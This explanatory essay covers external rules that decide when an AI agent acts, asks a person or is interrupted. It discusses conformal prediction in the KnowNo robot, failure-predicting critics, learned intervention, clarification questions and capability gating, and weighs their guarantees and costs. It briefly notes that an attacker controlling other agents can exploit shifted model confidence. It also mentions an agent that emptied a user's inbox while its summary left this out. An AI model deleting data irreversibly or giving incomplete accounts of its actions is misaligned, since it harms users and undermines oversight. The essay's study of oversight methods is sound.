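An operator can control when a model acts without retraining it. The model proposes an action, and separate software decides whether to carry it out, check something, ask the user or stop. One such rule, a confidence threshold, raised models' scores on RiskEval's hardest exam, but it used their stated confidence without checking its accuracy. The threshold can instead be set from the model's record on past cases.

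### The robot and the two bowls

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to the letter of each option is its confidence in that option.

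KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases with known answers. If exactly one option passes the cut-off, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the options that passed.

Suppose an operator wants the right option to pass at least 80% of the time, and has nine past cases. The model's confidence in the right step in each case was

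0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

With n cases and a tolerated error rate of ε, the cut-off is the k-th highest figure, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.30. If the next case comes from the same source as the other nine, the model's confidence in the correct step for that case is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten. It falls below 0.30 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% chance.

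| Confidence in the plastic bowl | Confidence in the metal bowl | Options that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.15 | Plastic | Heats the plastic bowl |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Both | Asks which bowl |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | Metal | Heats the metal bowl, without asking |

The last row is the kind of error that the method allows in up to 20% of cases.

### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues usually calibrated on 400 cases. They allow a 1% chance that the calibration cases are misleading, and otherwise guarantee that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks. To guarantee 85%, they set the cut-off as if the target were about 89%. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, that people answer the robot's questions correctly, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

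The method does not assume that the model's confidence is calibrated. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it was biased towards options D and E. The system still met its target in tests without a physical robot, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L. A poor confidence signal therefore makes the system ask more questions while errors stay within the limit the operator chose.

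The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, including those where a person helped. A robot with an 80% target might ask for help with half its tasks and get all of those right, but get 40% of the tasks it does alone wrong. If 90% of an agent's tasks are moving files and 10% are deleting them, it could meet a 90% target by getting every move right and every deletion wrong.

### When the cases change

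A cut-off calibrated on a small test inbox comes with no guarantee for a large real one. The model's confidence can also shift even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies models that are calibrated while answering alone and then deployed where they can read other agents' answers. Social pressure changes the models' confidence, so the old cut-off no longer gives the guaranteed coverage, and an attacker who controls the other agents can exploit this.

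An agent's own actions cause a similar problem, because they affect what it sees next. To address this, Ren and colleagues treat a whole run as one calibration case and score it by the model's lowest confidence in any right step, so a run with confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.4. If the lowest confidence passes the cut-off, so does every right step in the run. The calibration runs contain only right steps. In use, a person picks the right option whenever there is a choice, so the robot also stays on the right path as long as that option keeps passing. It therefore reaches situations unlike those in the calibration runs only after an error, when the run already counts as a failure.

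The researchers tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. With a 75% target, it completed 74% of 50 runs, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of runs.

Guaranteeing each step separately would be much weaker than guaranteeing the whole run, because the steps' error rates can add up. Lin and colleagues report that a newer method, by Kotte, sets the cut-offs for all stages of a pipeline together so that one guarantee covers them all.

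### Predicting failure and preventing it

Other rules monitor an agent and interrupt it when it seems likely to fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. On tasks it had not seen, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. The table shows the share of tasks completed without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

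| Agent | HotpotQA questions | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% → 55% | 19% → 14% | 6% → 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% → 70% | 34% → 31% | 15% → 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% → 38% | 47% → 17% | 16% → 17% |

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that the interruptions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they spoil, the change in the success rate is

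p × r − (1 − p) × d

Suppose an agent would fail 40 of 100 tasks if left alone, and interruptions rescue a quarter of the failures but spoil a fifth of the successes. They rescue 10 runs and spoil 12, so the agent completes two fewer tasks. On harder tasks, where it would fail 80 of 100, the same rates rescue 20 runs and spoil 4, so it completes 16 more. Interrupting helps only when the failure rate p is above d/(r + d), where r is the share of failures rescued and d is the share of successes spoiled. In this example, that threshold is about 44%.

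On HotpotQA, all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. After a single rollback, it might abandon that answer and search needlessly, which set off more interruptions. Qwen's success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random steps. The critic's timing therefore recovered about two of the eight points lost to random interruptions, and with only 100 questions, that two-point difference could be chance.

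Even a perfect predictor that interrupted only failing runs would have added just 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of about 50 tasks. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of tasks, and interruptions rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%, so the formula correctly predicted a gain. But at that failure rate, 50 tasks contain only five or six successes, so the 56% is a rough estimate. Some of the apparent rescues and losses may also be due to chance, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next without any interruption. This affects r and d more than the net result, because chance rescues and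 chance losses tend to cancel out.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) suggests another reason why accurate predictors may not help. They may mainly recognise hard tasks, as Hathidara's ALFWorld agent seems to have done, and knowing that a task is hard doesn't show when to interrupt a run. Lin and colleagues also point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would save one and nothing would save the other.

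### Learning where to step in

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) directly measured where help makes a difference. They took 1,864 runs by two open models on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, went back to every step before the last, and tried four kinds of help at each. The agent could reflect on its progress, get feedback from a critic, take its next action from a stronger model, or get advice based on earlier failures. They then let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

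On AppWorld, 14 measures of uncertainty together identified failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but they were much worse at identifying where to help. Even the best measure, the probability the model gave to its own step being right, ranked steps in an order that barely matched the actual benefit of helping at each one, with a typical correlation of 0.15. The agent's first mistake was also a poor guide to where to help. In runs that help could save, it was usually in the last third, while help did the most good in the middle.

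Li and colleagues then trained a separate program to estimate the benefit of help at each step from all 14 measures. It steps in only if the estimate is above a threshold, which they set to limit how many successful runs it disturbs, though the limit is not guaranteed to hold. The program raised average scores in all 12 settings, by a mean of 7.8 points, and beat the best of five earlier methods in 11 of them. Nearly half of the gain came from one model, Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld. The same model gained only about one point on AppWorld, where helping on every run would have lowered its score by 9.9 points.

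The program learned whether and where to step in, but not which kind of help to give. Letting it choose among the four kinds worked no better than always giving advice based on earlier failures. Half of the settings also involved rolling back a completed run, which isn't possible once an agent has sent an email.

### Asking about missing details

Some failures come from an incomplete request, and asking the user a question can prevent them. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for when an agent should ask about the details of a tool call. For example, if a user says "call Alex from work" and only one of the two Alexes in their contacts has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask which one to call.

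The rule scores each possible tool call by how many values its missing details could take. Suppose a user asks an agent to archive a folder and delete the original, but the request could mean either of two folders and any of five file formats. The ten combinations are equally likely, so the agent's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Learning the format would raise this to 50%, and learning the folder would raise it to 20%. The rule subtracts a penalty for repeated questions from each question's value. The agent then asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if none is high enough.

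Here the rule would ask about the format first, although deleting the wrong folder would be far worse than using the wrong format. The rule treats every mismatch with the user's wishes as equally bad. *Value of Information* (2026) avoids this by using Howard's method, in which the agent asks only if the expected value of the answer exceeds the burden of asking, though someone still has to supply the values.

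With Suri and colleagues' rule, GPT-4o got 60% of tool calls completely right on ambiguous requests, compared with 56% for the best alternative, and asked 1.4 questions per task instead of 2.6. But it asked roughly one question per task when the request left nothing out. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real users would react to the questions.

The user is often the wrong source for the information an agent lacks. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found that 89.1% of the missing information was about the world, such as what a database contained, and 10.9% was about the user. The agent in the backup example should check the disk before asking its user whether the backup exists, but only the user can say whether the originals still matter.

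An agent shouldn't always hand the cases it is least sure of to a person, because the person may be even less likely to be right. Lin and colleagues describe rules that compare the agent with the person it would ask. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of being right should keep the decision if the person has only a 55% chance.

### What caution costs

Questions take up users' time, and work stops until they answer. The sorting robot needed someone available in nearly every run, but asking roughly doubled its success rate. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors would do. For an agent that is 90% confident in the backup, for example, the half-point check is worthwhile if a wrong deletion loses 50 points, but not if it loses one.

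Asking also protects the files only if the user reads the question. Suppose the agent in the backup example asks its user to confirm the deletion, which costs half a point, and the user wrongly approves a share k of the deletions where no backup exists. At 90% confidence, asking is worth

0.9 − 0.1 × 50 × k − 0.5 = 0.4 − 5k

If k is above 8%, the agent would do better to leave the files alone. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on people giving faithful help, and they leave human error to future work.

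Requiring an agent to ask too many questions could let more harmful actions through. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 actions would be harmful. Under one rule, the agent asks about 10 actions, including 4 of the harmful ones, and the user reads carefully enough to stop 95% of those. On average, 1.2 harmful actions go ahead. Under another rule, the agent asks about all 100, and the user, tired of approving harmless requests, stops only 70% of the harmful ones. An average of 1.5 go ahead, and the user has answered ten times as many questions.

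The timing of a question also matters. Lin and colleagues argue that handing over control is most valuable before an irreversible action, while Vasudev and colleagues found that early interruptions did the most harm. The two claims are compatible, because the harmful interruptions came at the start of question-answering runs, which involved no irreversible actions. An operator could let the agent read and plan without interruption, then require a check just before it deletes or sends anything.

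### Outside rules and trained ones

A simple cut-off is easier to understand than behaviour trained into the model. An operator can read it, change it for a riskier task and find out afterwards why the agent asked. Learned rules lose some of this advantage. Li and colleagues' program, for example, combines 14 measures in ways that are hard to follow.

An outside rule also survives compaction, because it isn't stored in the model's context. However, a cut-off may need new calibration cases whenever the model or its tasks change, and Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 cases for multi-step tasks. Training can carry over to new subjects without new labels. In Aggarwal's experiment, it carried over from dice to share prices but failed unpredictably when the response format changed.

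Rules based on confidence need a signal that separates good actions from bad ones. Li and colleagues found that Gemma reported 100% confidence at 86% of its steps on AppWorld, so no threshold could distinguish among those steps. Bouchard and Chauhan found that no type of confidence measure was reliable for every model and kind of task. Conformal prediction can keep its guarantee even with a useless signal, but only if the agent asks about almost everything.

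Training can improve the signal, and an outside rule can then use it. Suri and colleagues also used their measure of uncertainty as a training reward, which raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% at choosing whether to call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline.

Some rules don't need a confidence signal. Lin and colleagues describe capability gating, in which the software grants or withholds classes of irreversible operations before the agent starts. If Yue's mail software had required her to click before any bulk deletion, and the agent couldn't click for her, it could not have emptied her inbox, no matter what its summary left out. But she would also have had to click before every bulk deletion she wanted.
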